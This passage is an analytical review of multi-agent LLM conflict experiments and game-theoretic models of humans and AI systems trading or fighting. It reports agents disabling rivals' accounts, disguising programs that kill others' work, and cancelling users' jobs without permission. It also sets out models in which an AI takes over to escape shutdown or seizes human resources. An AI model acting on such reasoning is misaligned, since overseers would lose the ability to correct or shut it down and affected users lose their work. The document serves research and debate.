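| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% | 62% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% | 10% | 74 rounds |

The names are misleading, because the "opportunistic" agents made far more requests than the "aggressive" ones. Mori and Johnson also call the types tribes, although the agents did not know who the others were and could not form groups. The types partly reflect the agents' instructions, since most agents received a one-line personality, and about three-quarters of those told they were optimists or followed trends ended up as opportunistic. When three agents competed for one unit, the system overloaded in 25% of rounds if all three were cautious and in 89% if all three were optimists.

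The scoring rule also encourages overload. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit when there is enough, or if it holds back when the system overloads. Otherwise it loses a point. If exactly two of the four agents make a request, they use the whole supply without overloading the system, but the two that held back each lose a point. If all four agents made requests with the same probability, and none could expect to score more by changing its own, each would make a request in 65% of rounds and the system would overload in 57%. The small models came close to this. They were told to collect points and, unsurprisingly, overloaded the system more often than agents deciding by coin flip would have.

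The larger models did worse than this self-interested benchmark, but Mori and Johnson warn that these models' runs may also have differed in personalities and other settings. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Mori and Johnson class 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models as aggressive, and agents of that type contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. But if overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds in those runs, with at least three agents making a request each time, the average agent must have contributed in at least 54% of rounds.

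### Seven small models and one place

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for one to six places, using models small enough to run on a phone or in a car. Each model predicted how many agents would seek a place in the next round from the numbers in recent rounds. A separate program turned this prediction into a probability that a place would be available, then adjusted it for the agent's disposition, which ranged from following the prediction to doing the opposite. The scoring rule was the same as before.

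Varied models that adapted to their results almost never overloaded the system when there was more than about one place for every two agents, but they overloaded it more than the simplest agents did when there were fewer places. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run cheap, identical software, while seven cars sharing five stations should run more sophisticated software. But the simplest agents in the comparison choose at random, with odds already set to match the number of places. With two places for seven agents, each seeks access with a probability of two in seven, so average demand equals capacity from the start. Cheap software would do as well only if somebody gave it the correct ratio.

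In one version the agents also formed factions, usually two opposing groups of three and one agent alone. Under rules Johnson built into the experiment, agents gain loyalty to a faction while it does well, and when their loyalty runs low they move to the faction whose disposition is closest to theirs. With two places, factions cut overload by about 12 percentage points, but because these rules were built in, the experiment cannot show that AI agents form factions on their own.

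When the resource had room for only one of the seven agents, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet one faction won in 84.2% of rounds. Johnson describes this as some individuals profiting while the group fails. But an agent also "wins" by holding back during an overload, which earns it a point but no access to the resource. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so at least 89% of the faction's wins must have come from holding back. An agent that never sought access could have won even more often.

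Counting finished work avoids this problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each agent one job to complete before a deadline and a choice of two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained, the larger server could take six and the smaller could take two, and the agents had just learned that the larger server was working again after a failure. When the agents knew that such a recovery would last, those running Claude Haiku 5.5 all chose the larger server in all 24 repetitions, so they completed six jobs instead of a possible eight. Each agent had a two in three chance of success, but any one agent that switched alone to the smaller server would have been certain to succeed.

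All five recent models in the study left some capacity unused. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent a different number, without telling it what the number was for, the agents spread out more and completed more jobs. This suggests that much of the waste came from agents being too similar, which is easier to fix than a real conflict of interest.

### Selfish instructions in large groups

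The interests do conflict in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Three models each described strategies in words and then turned them into computer programs, which played in groups of up to 256. The researchers asked for selfish strategies in half the cases and strategies that served the group in the other half.

In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which doubles in value and is then shared equally. In the shared resource game, players harvest a resource such as a forest, and they destroy it permanently if everyone takes as much as possible in even one round. In the disaster game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute.

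Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher scores. In the table, 0% welfare is the worst possible total for the group and 100% is the best.

| Game | Unselfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Unselfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
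| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The selfish attitude spreads even though it leaves everyone poorer, as heavy spending on arms did in the earlier contest over a prize of 100. Group size matters partly because of the game's design. The pool always doubles, so a player who contributes one unit gets half a unit back in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of unselfish players, and such groups do well enough that others copy them.

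In this experiment, users decided which instructions to give the models, so the models did not choose to be selfish. The users could not punish anyone, make agreements or learn who had taken too much. Willis and colleagues present the results as a warning about large groups without institutions for doing these things, not as a forecast.

### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each user has a separate agent with a single agent that serves everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that cannot cover all their jobs. Teams running Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the most valuable work that the budget allowed, while a single Opus 5 agent completed 64%. Claude Sonnet 5 teams completed 12%, and a single Sonnet 5 agent completed 32%. When team members could not send messages, the Opus 5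 teams fell to 7% and the Sonnet 5 teams to 2%.

These losses came more from inactivity than from fighting. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. Some agents did use mild force, though. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more than runs of the same scenario without it. The total achieved can therefore rise while some users lose their work, so it is a poor measure of whether the agents respected each other's claims.

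Giving Claude teams of 4 and 8 a leader instructed to maximise total value lifted their results above those of the single agent. In another setting, a fully booked clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave Opus 5 teams clearer instructions about urgent patients, and their success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Using separate agents is therefore not inherently wasteful, at least where someone has the authority to set rules that all of them follow, but nobody has that authority over states that compete for land.

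### The choice between attack and peace

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents chose between attacking and doing nothing. Each game lasted up to ten rounds and ended as soon as an agent attacked. Each of four models played 20 games in each of four versions, 320 in total. The table gives the share of games that ended in war, meaning at least one agent attacked.

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents, known end | Two agents that can talk |
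|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The instructions rank attacking while the other agent does nothing as the best outcome, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and finally doing nothing while the other agent attacks. In a single round, attacking is therefore better whatever the other agent does. Attacking carries no penalty, and agents cannot defend themselves or hit back. Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but the agents have a motive beyond safety, because they are told from the start that attacking a peaceful neighbour is better than peace.

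The instructions gave no numbers and did not specify whether results add up across rounds. If they do, and the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, an attack in the first round earns at most 4 points, while ten rounds of peace earn 30. But if only the last round counts, attacking is always best. Both readings are reasonable, so part of the gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet may come from how they interpreted the rules rather than how aggressive they are.

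The ambiguity matters even more when the agents know that there will be exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 and Gemini often reasoned backwards that attacking is the better choice in round ten, so there is no reason to keep the peace in round nine, and so on back to the start. This is a standard argument in game theory, but it holds only for some payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a peaceful ninth round followed by a mutual attack earns 3 + 2 = 5 points, while attacking in round nine earns 4, so two rational agents could keep the peace until the last round. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, waiting earns 1 + 0 = 1 and attacking earns 2, so the argument works. The instructions did not specify which case applied, but the agents went to war in all 80 games in which they knew there would be ten rounds, 60 times in the first round.

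Adding a third agent changed the agents' behaviour less than the rise in wars suggests. GPT-5 Mini went to war in 75% of two-agent games, the rate expected if each agent attacked half the time. At that same rate of attack, three agents would go to war in 87.5% of games. The actual figure was 95%, a difference of one or two games out of 20. The same calculation roughly predicts the results for GPT-5 and Gemini. Only Sonnet clearly became more warlike, going from no wars to six.

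There were 34 wars when agents could send messages and 52 when they couldn't. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round onwards, yet 33 of the 34 wars began in the first round. This suggests that most of the improvement came from agents expecting to be able to talk, whereas Chupilkin credits communication with helping them to build trust. Even without messages, peace that survived the first round lasted in 28 of 29 games.

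### Scarcity and the wording of instructions

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents, each with 20 units of energy, side by side in a simulated world with no food. An agent used at least one unit per step and died when it had none left. It could share energy with the other agent, or kill it and take its energy. The researchers gave the agents no ranking of outcomes.

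GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50% each. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. When the instructions called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change. These percentages fit a sample of only six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that training on huge amounts of text gives models something like a survival instinct. The evidence for a general instinct is weak, since most of the models never attacked under the same threat and one word could change the results so much.

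Wording can also make models more willing to take part in violence. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two imaginary nations compete for a scarce resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in a board game. Launching always wins this game, and the other side cannot retaliate. A model that launches has found the best move, so the result is little evidence of what it would do if launching had drawbacks.

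### Dividing forces across battlefields

A group that decides to fight must also decide where to send its forces. Game theorists study this with the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide equal forces across several battlefields and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. For *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues held tournaments of a version in which each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever wins more states wins the game.

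The best entries usually concentrated their trips on about five of the nine states and left a few in the others in case the opponent had neglected them. An even split, the obvious plan, puts 11 trips in each of eight states and 12 in the ninth. It loses to a plan with 12 trips in each of eight states and 4 in the other, which in turn loses to one that gives up a few more states to be stronger elsewhere. A player who gives up too many states can no longer win a majority.

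In the final tournament, 207 human strategies and 207 strategies from language models all played each other. People took all the top ten places, and the winner scored 357 points out of a possible 413. About 27% of the models' strategies were close to an even split, compared with 7% of the human ones. The models also favoured certain numbers, and 43% of their allocations ended in the digit 1.

The title *Not Yet* fairly summarizes the top ten but not the whole field. Human strategies averaged about 238 points and the models' strategies about 175, based on the published scores. Small and older models pulled the models' average down. The four best models, all from 2025, already beat the human average, with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268.

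The models' tendency to choose similar numbers would weaken a real defence if an attacker can exploit a predictable defender, as in the game of Reddmann and colleagues. A rival with access to the same model could use it to generate hundreds of plans and prepare for the most common ones. But each player in the tournament submitted a single plan without seeing any results, so the tournament does not show how well models adapt after fighting the same opponent several times.

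### People with AI partners

People may treat an AI partner differently from a human one, which would matter in a group that contains both. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested this with 236 people in groups of three, adding a computer-controlled fourth player to each group. They told some groups that this player was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, players had 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool then grew by half, and the players shared it equally.

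Contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, regardless of the fourth player's label. The average difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5. They conclude that people respond to what their group does, not to whether one member is an AI.

Participants could easily ignore the label, because they saw only the group's total contribution and never what the fourth player had done. That player was a simple program that always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average. When it gave everything, everyone earned 37.5 more tokens per round than when it gave nothing. Since even this large difference had no clear effect on how much people contributed, the label's lack of effect is only weak evidence that people are indifferent to it.

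Mutzner and colleagues also cite experiments in which people cooperated less with machines, including one where they believed that all their partners were machines. The researchers suggest that a human majority may have prevented this in their own groups. Their result therefore applies best to a mixed group whose members cannot see who contributed what, and much less to a group of people who know they face a separate group of AI systems.

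### Newer models with real tools

In most of these games, agents choose from a short list of moves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents devised their own attacks without being offered any. Three copies of a Claude model worked on the same machine for four hours. Each had to rewrite the same program, but in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first.

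All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept killing the others' work, and disguised those programs as harmless ones. In 120 runs per model, most conflicts between agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end, while 98% of those between agents running the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out, then let them back in and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force more quickly.

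This is stronger evidence about attack than Chupilkin's game, because the agents had real tools and no instructions that ranked attacking above peace. But the three tasks could not all succeed, and the agents had no way to split the prize, whereas groups that compete for land or energy can divide it, trade or pay each other. The agents could ask a human to step in, and many of those that made a truce did.

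In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity, and their behaviour resembled a wasteful arms race. They wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted.

The exact rates in all these experiments will probably go out of date quickly, since the outcome of the conflict over the shared machine changed so much between versions of Claude. Effects that follow from the rules of a game may last longer. For example, a third agent adds another possible attacker whichever model it runs on, and identical agents tend to crowd the same server unless something makes them act differently.

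None of these experiments tests the central choice in the guns-versus-butter models. No agent could invest in growth, build a defence, or fall behind by arming too much or too little. Even the basic contest over a prize is largely unstudied with AI agents. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) looked for published studies comparing language models with people in such contests and found none. It is therefore unknown whether a poorer AI agent would fight harder than a richer one, as the poorer human players did in Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith's experiments.

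## Humans and AI systems as two parties that can trade or fight

The experiments above put a few AI agents into small contests with one another. If AI systems became able to resist human control, they might compete with humans on a much larger scale for computers, energy and materials. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this as a game between two players, humanity and a capable AI with different goals. They conclude that the two would probably fight under current law, and that letting AIs own property and make contracts would give both sides a better reason to keep the peace.

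### Why both sides attack

The model applies to AIs of moderate power, which humans cannot reliably control but which would run real risks in a war. Each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell:

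| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The outcomes rank in the same order as in a single round of Chupilkin's attack game, so each side again does better by attacking whatever the other does. Both attack and end with 1,000 each instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

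These payoffs assume that attacking an unprepared opponent brings a large advantage. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible, but think present law makes conflict likely. Under it, an AI is its owner's property. If the AI's goals differ from the owner's, the owner has good reason to replace it with a more obedient one, and the police and courts would support the owner. Threatening the AI with punishment would hardly deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

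### A right not to be shut down

An obvious remedy is a law that forbids humans to delete AIs but still lets owners make them work. Suppose that under this law an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so neither side attacks.

Salib and Goldstein think this peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000, so the arrangement must produce over 4,000 in total. If attacking a peaceful opponent earned 3,999 instead of 5,000, the total would be too small, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The AI might also doubt the promise, because every concession leaves humans worse off and they could later revoke it.

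Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives more weight to the danger of shutdown. In this model, an AI earns one unit of reward per period and values each period at a fraction γ of the one before. Humans shut it down with chance p in each period, unless it pays a cost C to take over, after which it is safe forever. Taking over is worthwhile if

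C < γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, the limit is about 49, so the AI would sacrifice up to that many periods' worth of reward to make itself safe. If p falls to 0.1%, the limit falls to about 8. If p is zero, the AI would not take over even if it had to sacrifice no reward. A fully believable promise never to shut the AI down would therefore remove its reason to fight.

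The two models give different results because Saklakov's AI gains only safety from a takeover, while Salib and Goldstein's also gains the resources humans were using. Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, an AI already facing a 1% risk of shutdown per period would need a better than 51% chance of success for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside.

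### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Courts could then enforce small deals between the two sides, such as an exchange of computing time for a new vaccine. The two sides could not rely on a contract not to fight, because a war might leave no court to enforce it. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

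This calculation ignores that people, and perhaps AIs, value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just increase the number of deals required, but sometimes no number is enough. If each deal is worth 0.999 times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The fraction must be above 0.9994 for trade to beat attack. This means valuing gains a year away at 80% or more of their present value if there is one deal a day, and at more than 99.94% if there is one deal a year. Peace therefore depends on large or frequent trade. The calculation also leaves out the 3,000 each side gets from peace without trade. If the gains from trade were added to that, and later gains counted in full, 667 deals would be enough.

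The paper's appendix gives an example with exactly three rounds, in which both sides trade to the end. They keep trading only because an attacker gives up everything it gained earlier. If it kept those gains, each side would attack in the last round to get 10 instead of 4, and would then have reason to attack earlier too. Salib and Goldstein say elsewhere that peace requires trade with no fixed end. Future trade must always be worth more than an attack, however rich past trade has made both sides.

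Even then, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to trade if it trusts the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack. If future trade is worth 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will trade before trading is the better choice. The threshold falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to 17% at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work for nothing, because a concession is a more believable sign of good intentions when it requires a real sacrifice.

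*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects to models in which each side moves once and can only attack or surrender, because they leave out such signals. Repeated trade addresses part of this objection. But the players in Salib and Goldstein's model still care only about their own payoffs, whereas real players might also respond to fairness.

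Dependence on the other side can also reduce the incentive to attack. In a 2025 extension of the model, an AI that depends moderately on humans gets a payoff of 4,000 from attacking them and 3,500 from peace, so it still attacks. With deeper dependence, it gets 3,000 from attacking and 4,000 from peace. Humans also do better under peace, so peace becomes an equilibrium. The AI would then attack only if it thought the chance of a human attack was above 67%, and humans would attack only if they thought the chance of an AI attack was above 80%.

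Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one review, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. But in these cases both sides were human, and neither could easily replace the other's labour with machines.

### Bargaining and the failure to agree

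Rivals can also divide what they are fighting over. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Suppose humans and AIs contest a pot of 100, humans have a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war would leave humans with 50 and AIs with 30, so both sides would prefer any peaceful split that gives humans between 50 and 70. The width of this range, 20, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

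(Goldstein's version has war destroy a share of the pot instead, and misstates one end of the range. A side can receive up to the whole pot minus what its rival expects from war.)

If some deal is always better than war, we need to explain why wars happen. One reason is that each side may be too optimistic about its chance of winning. Suppose the AIs think their chance is 0.7, not 0.4. They now demand at least 60, while humans still demand 50, and together these demands exceed the pot of 100. With these costs, agreement is impossible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2.

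Goldstein thinks that humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war. Scores on tests of AI abilities do not translate into chances of winning, and there have been no past wars between humans and AIs. Each side also has reason to bluff. Uncertainty about the outcome is not enough to cause a war, because both sides might be equally uncertain. But Goldstein expects humans to be overconfident, since many doubt that AIs could ever be serious opponents. Better tests of military abilities and realistic war games could bring the two sides' estimates closer together.

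Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at focal points, which are boundaries that both sides recognise without discussion, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These usually work because each side has something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests separating civilian AIs from military ones and giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica.

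In the bargaining model, however, a more destructive war widens the range of agreements that both sides prefer to fighting. If each side lost 25 by fighting instead of 10, both would prefer any peace that gave humans between 35 and 85. The lack of focal points could therefore make wars worse but less frequent, provided that both sides understood the danger beforehand.

### When one side is growing stronger

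Two sides that agree about everything may still fight if their relative power is about to change. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war but one cannot commit to keeping it. Goldstein expects AIs to gain power as developers use more data and computing, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as AIs help build better AIs.

Suppose the pot is 100 in each of five periods. Humans would win a war now with a chance of 0.6, but from the second period onwards their chance is 0.3. War costs each side 10 once, and the winner keeps the pot in all remaining periods. If humans fight now, they can expect

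0.6 × 500 − 10 = 290

The most the AIs can offer in the first period is the whole 100. From the second period, they could expect 0.7 × 400 − 10 = 270 from war, so they will not accept less. That leaves humans at most 130 from the last four periods, and peace is worth at most

100 + 130 = 230

Humans therefore fight, although war wastes 20. The AIs can expect only 190 from the war, so both sides would gain from a deal that gave humans 300 and AIs 200. But humans know that the AIs would have a strong incentive to demand more once they were stronger.

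The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the humans' chance of winning fell in equal steps and reached 0.3 only in the fifth period, peace would be possible, because humans would still be strong enough in the second period to claim up to 220 of the remaining 400. Peace would also be possible after a sudden fall to no lower than 0.45. This supports Goldstein's proposal to limit how fast AIs improve. But the limit is difficult to negotiate, since an AI that accepts it, or accepts an off-switch, gives up some of its future power.

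### Whether rights speed up the loss of power

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer. In the five-period example, whether it does so depends on how much trade adds. Suppose trade adds a fixed amount to the pot every period, and war would end trade. If humans received all the extra, 12 a period would raise the most they could get from peace to 290, the same as from war. If they received half, trade would have to add 24 a period.

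The rights that are meant to make peace more attractive to humans could also make it more dangerous, because AIs could use money from trade to buy computers, weapons or political influence. If this reduced the humans' later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.2, trade would have to add 20 a period instead of 12 for humans to prefer peace, even if they received the whole gain.

Salib and Goldstein reply that war with moderately powerful AIs is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it. They accept that a later war might be much more dangerous. If humans took 60 in the first period and then had to fight with a 0.3 chance of winning, they could expect only 170 in total, compared with 290 from fighting at once.

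To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would impose duties along with the rights. AIs would have to report how they use computing power, improve themselves only under human oversight, and avoid investing in weapons. Penalties would depend on both the immediate harm and how much the violation helped the AI gain power. Once AIs own property, fines could deter them because they would have something to lose, but only while humans can still collect the fines.

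Salib and Goldstein also think that granting rights too early carries little risk, because humans would probably withdraw them if AIs did something frightening. But this weakens their case for early rights as a believable promise, because an AI has less reason to rely on rights that humans can easily withdraw.

### An AI that no longer needs human workers

Trade protects humans only while they have something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even if AIs became better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might similarly pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for more valuable work.

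This argument shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than theft. Suppose a person uses 10 units of energy and does work that is worth 3 units to an AI. The AI gains 1 unit by paying 2 for the work, but it could gain 10 by taking the person's energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy could have strong reason to let humans starve. Their case is much better for an AI short of chips, because people do not need chips to survive.

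Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI too strong for humans to punish. It can steal everything, which earns it S now but only s in each later period, because people then produce less or move to a rival AI's territory. Or it can take a moderate amount, T, in every period. If it values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, it takes the moderate amount when

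δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, δ must be at least two-thirds. An AI that could steal only once might still pay people in advance if they would otherwise produce just enough to live on. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI, no way to punish it and nowhere for people to go.

This conclusion depends heavily on s. If the AI could use the land and energy better without humans, s might be 60 instead of 10. The AI would then earn more by stealing everything, however patient it was. Even where Thompson's argument holds, people may survive without prospering. Thompson compares the restrained AI to an autocrat who taxes subjects lightly enough to keep them working, and says the same reasoning would apply to a slave-owner.

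An AI's patience makes peace more likely in Thompson's model but less likely in Saklakov's. This is because Thompson's AI is already out of danger and wants a share of what people will produce later, while Saklakov's is in danger until it takes over. Making AIs care less about the future could therefore reduce the risk that they resist shutdown, but Thompson warns that it could also make a powerful AI more destructive.

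### More than two parties

All these models treat humanity as one player. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gets the benefit of shutting down a troublesome AI, while much of the danger falls on everyone else. Suppose a replacement is worth 10 to the company, and shutting down the old AI brings a 1% chance of a war in which humanity would lose 5,000. The expected loss is 50, but if the company bears only a hundredth of that, or 0.5, it goes ahead. An AI deciding whether to trust humans therefore has to consider what each company and government might do, not only what would be best for humanity.

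Salib and Goldstein reply that models of war routinely treat countries as single players, and that law can coordinate millions of people. A law against destroying AIs could make an AI company bear some of the risk it creates. But one country's laws do not bind companies elsewhere, and an AI might trade with some people while it fought others. Humans could also lose their share without any war, if AIs outcompeted them.

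The AIs may not act together either. Salib and Goldstein think that many copies of one system could act as a single player if they shared the same goals and could coordinate. *Against Coercion* (2026) instead expects several distinct AIs. It proposes giving them legal ownership of their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computers they run on, and argues that none of them would then try to dominate the others.

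Having several AIs does not necessarily protect humans. Suppose humans have a strength of 40 and each of two AIs has 30, and they divide a pot of 100 in proportion to strength. If the AIs join forces against humans in a contest with m = 2, they can expect 69 between them, or about 35 each, before subtracting losses from the war, and humans can expect 31 instead of 40. But if one AI joins humans against the other, and the partners divide their winnings by strength, that AI can expect 36. This is slightly more than it gets by joining the other AI, as long as it trusts humans to share. At m = 1, no alliance gains anything.

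There is little formal research on such alliances. Saklakov notes that two AIs with their own goals might cooperate against humans or compete with each other, but proves no results for this case. The 2025 extension of Salib and Goldstein's model also leaves games with three or four players for later work.

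## Whether groups with humane values can keep their share against power-maximising rivals

Humans could stay at peace with AI systems and still lose most of the world's resources, if rivals that care only about growth and power save more, expand faster or have fewer scruples. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives a reason to think this need not happen. Suppose humans and the AIs that serve them hold 99% of all resources, and an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with theirs) holds 1%. If humans can do anything the unaligned AI can do, each 1% they hold should gain as much influence as the AI's 1%, so they should keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

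This argument rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain it a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can later use it for whatever they turn out to want. A humane group could build power stations, factories and weapons just as its rival does, then use the results to provide good lives once the competition is over. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments about AI safety, not as an established fact.

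### The proof behind the 99%

Christiano's argument builds on a proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's model, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a total that is always 1. The game is symmetric, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition, and they know that the last player will expand east with a 70% chance and west with a 30% chance. If each coalition member chooses at random with the same odds, all 100 players are in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the total and the coalition 99%. Against ten rivals with a joint plan, a coalition of 90 can split into nine teams of ten that each copy the rivals' plan. The coalition doesn't need to be better coordinated than its rivals or to know which direction is richer.

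The proof guarantees a coalition its full proportional share only at certain sizes, such as a half, two-thirds or 99%. In some games, a coalition just below two-thirds can't get more than half. A minority has no guarantee. In one of Taylor's examples, only players who choose the same action as the majority receive anything. If 51 players pick one of 100 actions at random and all take it, the other 49 have to guess, and can expect less than 1% of the total between them. Humans who began with 49% of resources could therefore lose almost everything in a symmetric game.

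The 99% is also an average, so if one player ends up with everything, there is a 99% chance that the winner belongs to the coalition and a 1% chance that the coalition gets nothing. Because the total is always 1, players can't destroy anything, so the model leaves out the main loss from the wars and arms races in the earlier models.

Taylor also points out that real strategies depend on circumstances. A group in a desert can't copy a rival's harbour. It has to work out what the rival's general approach would imply in its own position, and Taylor leaves open how it could do this.

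### Where copying fails

Christiano's post raises eleven objections to the assumption. One is that making an AI safe may make it less capable, for example because humans have to check its decisions. Another is that humans are easier to hurt. An unaligned AI could use pandemics or food shortages against them, and they would have no equivalent weapon because it doesn't eat or fall ill. A third is that humans disagree with one another, while a single AI can follow one plan.

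Many people care less about the distant future than an AI might, so they would invest less in it. Christiano expects this to give the AI a one-time advantage at the start, not one that keeps growing. Wei Dai replied in the comments that even a one-time loss could amount to most of the future's potential value. Christiano was more worried that people would hand their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

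Dai's main objection was that if an AI respects its users' wishes, it will also respect their mistakes. If the users don't understand a rival's strategy, they won't ask for anything like it. Christiano answered that users don't have to ask for a particular strategy. They can tell an AI to gain flexible influence and make sure that they stay in control of it, rather than telling it to start a car company. This answers the objection only if users can trust an AI with such a broad instruction.

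Even holding 99% of resources may not protect humans from a surprise attack. If an AI with the other 1% could kill everyone else, the equivalent human strategy would be to destroy the AI first. But humans may not know that it exists, or that it is hostile, until it is too late to do so.

### Waste that hurts everyone and competition that favours one side

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that people often confuse two ways competition can defeat good values. In one, competition leaves every party worse off than they could have been. For example, two civilisations that burn most of their fuel racing for the same stars would both prefer a slower race. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this problem because every party wants an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

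In some cases, competition favours certain values over others, and the favoured side has no reason to give up its advantage. A group that refuses to lie, steal or exploit others has fewer strategies to choose from. A group that wants its successors to share its values has to spend time checking them, while one that doesn't need this can build them faster. In these cases the strategy-stealing assumption is false, because the humane group could copy its rival only by giving up what it cares about.

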